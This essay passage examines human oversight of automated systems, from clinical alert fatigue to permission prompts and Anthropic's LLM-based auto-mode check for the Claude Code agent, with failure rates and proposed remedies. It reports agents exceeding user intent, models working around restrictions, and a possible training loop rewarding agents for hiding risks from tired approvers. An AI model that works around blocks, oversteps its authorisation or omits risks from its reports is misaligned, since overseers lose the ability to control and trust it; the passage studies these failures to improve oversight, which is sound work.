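Overriding an alert can be the right decision. In the example with 59 alerts, a clinician who dismissed every false alert and no others would show perfect judgement and have an override rate of 85 percent. Dismissing 85 percent of the alerts at random would give the same rate, but seven or eight of the nine patients in danger would be ignored. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know which alerts were correct.

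People can also trust a system too much and accept its suggestions even when they are wrong, a tendency called automation bias. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The most experienced group gave the right rating 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

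Both problems could affect a clinician who works with a fear module. After many false alerts, the clinician may dismiss a correct one. The clinician may also assume that a patient without an alert is safe. In the example, one patient in danger gets no alert. If clinicians check such patients less carefully than they would without the module, the module loses part of its benefit.

### Permission prompts for coding agents

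A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for permission before each of these actions by default. In March 2026, Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts, and it warned of "approval fatigue". By August, the share was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

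Many people avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission checks switched off. About half of command-line users have written rules that approve certain commands in advance, and most of these rules are broad enough to let the agent run almost any command.

People seem to supervise agents differently as they gain experience. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of work steps compared with about 5 percent for new users. They thus approve fewer individual actions and step in when they see something wrong. This takes less effort, but it can't prevent an irreversible action that the user notices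 too late.

Users who approve 97 percent of prompts may still be reviewing them carefully. If one prompt in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent. As with clinical alerts, it is more useful to measure whether people reject the right ones.

Anthropic tested whether people would reject dangerous commands in permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

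An automated check, which uses a language model to judge each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed only 6 that they blocked.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 |

By these figures, a second look by the testers would add little. They caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed, or about 5 percent, so using both would raise the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers and the check tended to miss the same commands, so combining them would help less than if their mistakes were independent.

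The result probably exaggerates how many such commands people miss in their own work. The testers had no projects or data to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a study could do real damage. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its own product. But even if people caught twice as many as the testers did, they would still miss nearly three quarters. By comparison, the adviser on Route B, the risky road from earlier, had to catch about 39 percent of dangers before asking was worthwhile.

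### What the automated check misses

Anthropic made this check, called auto mode, the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026. The check is given the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken justification can't influence it.

Anthropic had measured the check's errors in March. The check blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 actions from ordinary work inside the company, and it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses the researchers examined, the check correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some work has not given it permission to delete the work's history.

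Data from real use favour the check, but they are weaker evidence than the experiment. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The difference may not be due to the check, because people may choose different modes for different kinds of work.

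When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, control returns to the user. This spares users most of the false alarms, but it relies on the agent to respect a block rather than try to get around it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its models worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

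Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In March it said auto mode could be a step backwards for anyone already reviewing every action carefully. That advice is sound for a careful reviewer, but the experiment suggests that careful review is rare after the first few dozen prompts.

### How oversight can weaken the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the design of current agents makes people worse at overseeing them. They agree that agents need supervision during operation, because nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance. But they object that developers ask users to supervise agents without giving them the means to do it well.

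A user has to judge the agent's steps while pursuing their own goal. To judge a step properly, they need to know the agent's plan, what it has already done and what the step might affect. This information is long, technical and scattered, and it appears faster than anyone can read it. Most approvals are routine, so people start responding quickly and out of habit, and they do not easily switch to careful analysis when an unusual request arrives. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

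The second part of the argument concerns skill. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As a machine does more of the work, its operators get less practice and know less about the current situation, yet they must still take over when something unusual happens. Mitchell and colleagues expect the same with AI agents. A programmer who stops writing code loses the ability to recognise bad code, and a beginner who always uses an agent may never acquire it.

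They also describe a feedback loop that could make the agents worse. Developers often train and evaluate agents on signals such as user approval. Suppose tired users approve 97 percent of plans that come with a short, confident summary, but only 90 percent of plans that list their risks. Training on approval then rewards the agent for leaving the risks out, even though the plans may be equally dangerous. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval stops being a good measure of whether someone checked the work.

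Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about fatigue, since the testers caught far fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but it provides no evidence of a lasting loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues base that claim on research into other kinds of automation, users' own reports and early experiments, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They present the feedback loop as a possibility, and no experiment has yet shown it in a deployed agent.

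### Ways to keep people alert

The remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose fall partly to developers, who design the agent, and partly to the organisations that use it.

Developers can make people think before they approve. They can ask users to record their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, which counters anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The neurosurgeon in the aneurysm example could write down an estimate of the bleeding risk before seeing the 7 percent figure. At important moments, an agent could also offer several options instead of one to accept or reject, or ask what evidence would change the user's mind.

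Developers can also save people's attention for decisions that need it. An agent could be allowed to act freely within clear limits and present related changes together when it finishes a piece of work. Software can check anything that does not require human judgement.

Organisations can test oversight by planting known errors and checking whether the overseer notices them. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a large test of this kind. Testing one person this way is less precise, because someone who catches all 20 planted errors could still be missing up to 14 percent of similar ones, at the 95 percent confidence level. Oversight may also be failing if review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or if review times do not rise when the agent's work becomes more complicated. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. Staff may also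 learn to satisfy the measure, for example by leaving a request open longer without reading it.

Regular breaks and changes of task limit overseers' fatigue, and doing some of the work without AI can help them keep their skills. Organisations should also avoid choosing an overseer who benefits when the agent's work is approved, such as an employee whose bonus depends on the volume of output.

Most of these methods come from research on other technologies, and Mitchell and colleagues did not test them on AI agents. They also take time, and early evidence suggests that users dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. A company that added such checks could lose customers to competitors.

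Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an agent differs from using a search engine, which returns documents for a person to judge. An agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while the plan is still unfolding, so they question the expectation that users will adapt as they did to search engines. They agree that better explanations would help, but people seldom read explanations in detail, and a wrong explanation can mislead them. They also point out that training may reward the behaviour that oversight should catch if it depends on ratings from tired people, which weakens the hope that better training will make oversight unnecessary.

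### Fewer questions, better chosen

Reducing the number of prompts would help less than the figures on fatigue suggest. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers caught only about 17 percent of the dangerous commands, so fatigue isn't the only problem. Prompts for dangerous commands also have to look different from routine ones and give people a reason to stop and think.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3 percent of individual actions. A plan is easier to understand than a single command, and the user usually has an opinion about it. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the higher rate shows that they are engaged without showing that they notice danger.

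An automated check can raise the share of approval requests that involve real danger. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 5 of which are dangerous. If a person has to approve them all, one request in 200 involves real danger. Anthropic reported a check that blocked 89 percent of dangerous actions and 0.4 percent of harmless ones. At those rates, a check would stop about 8 of the 1,000 actions, roughly half of them dangerous, and a person could much more easily take 8 requests seriously than 1,000.

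How the system handles a blocked action matters as much as how many questions it asks. If the person saw those 8 actions and still rejected only 13.6 percent of the dangerous ones, nearly 4 of the 5 dangerous actions would go ahead after the check had stopped them, in addition to the one it was likely to miss. A blocked action should therefore stay blocked unless the person makes a deliberate effort to allow it. Auto mode applies this rule to actions such as sending secrets outside the company. To take one of these actions, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

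Fewer questions could also make the remaining ones harder to answer. Someone who hasn't been asked to approve anything for three hours may not know what the agent has been doing, which is the situation that worries Mitchell and colleagues. The experiment with the paid testers did not cover this situation, because the testers saw prompts throughout their sessions. A summary of the agent's recent work might help if it draws on the record of actions and not only on the agent's own account.

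Researchers could test the medical fear module much as Anthropic tested its prompts. Clinicians would work through simulated patients, some of them in danger, and the researchers would vary how many false alerts came before a correct one. Some clinicians would see the module's alerts, some would work without it, and some would record their own estimate before seeing any alert. The study would need to count both the harm the alerts prevented and the treatments that came too late because of them. It should also include dangerous cases that the module fails to flag, because a clinician's trust in the system could do the most harm in those cases.
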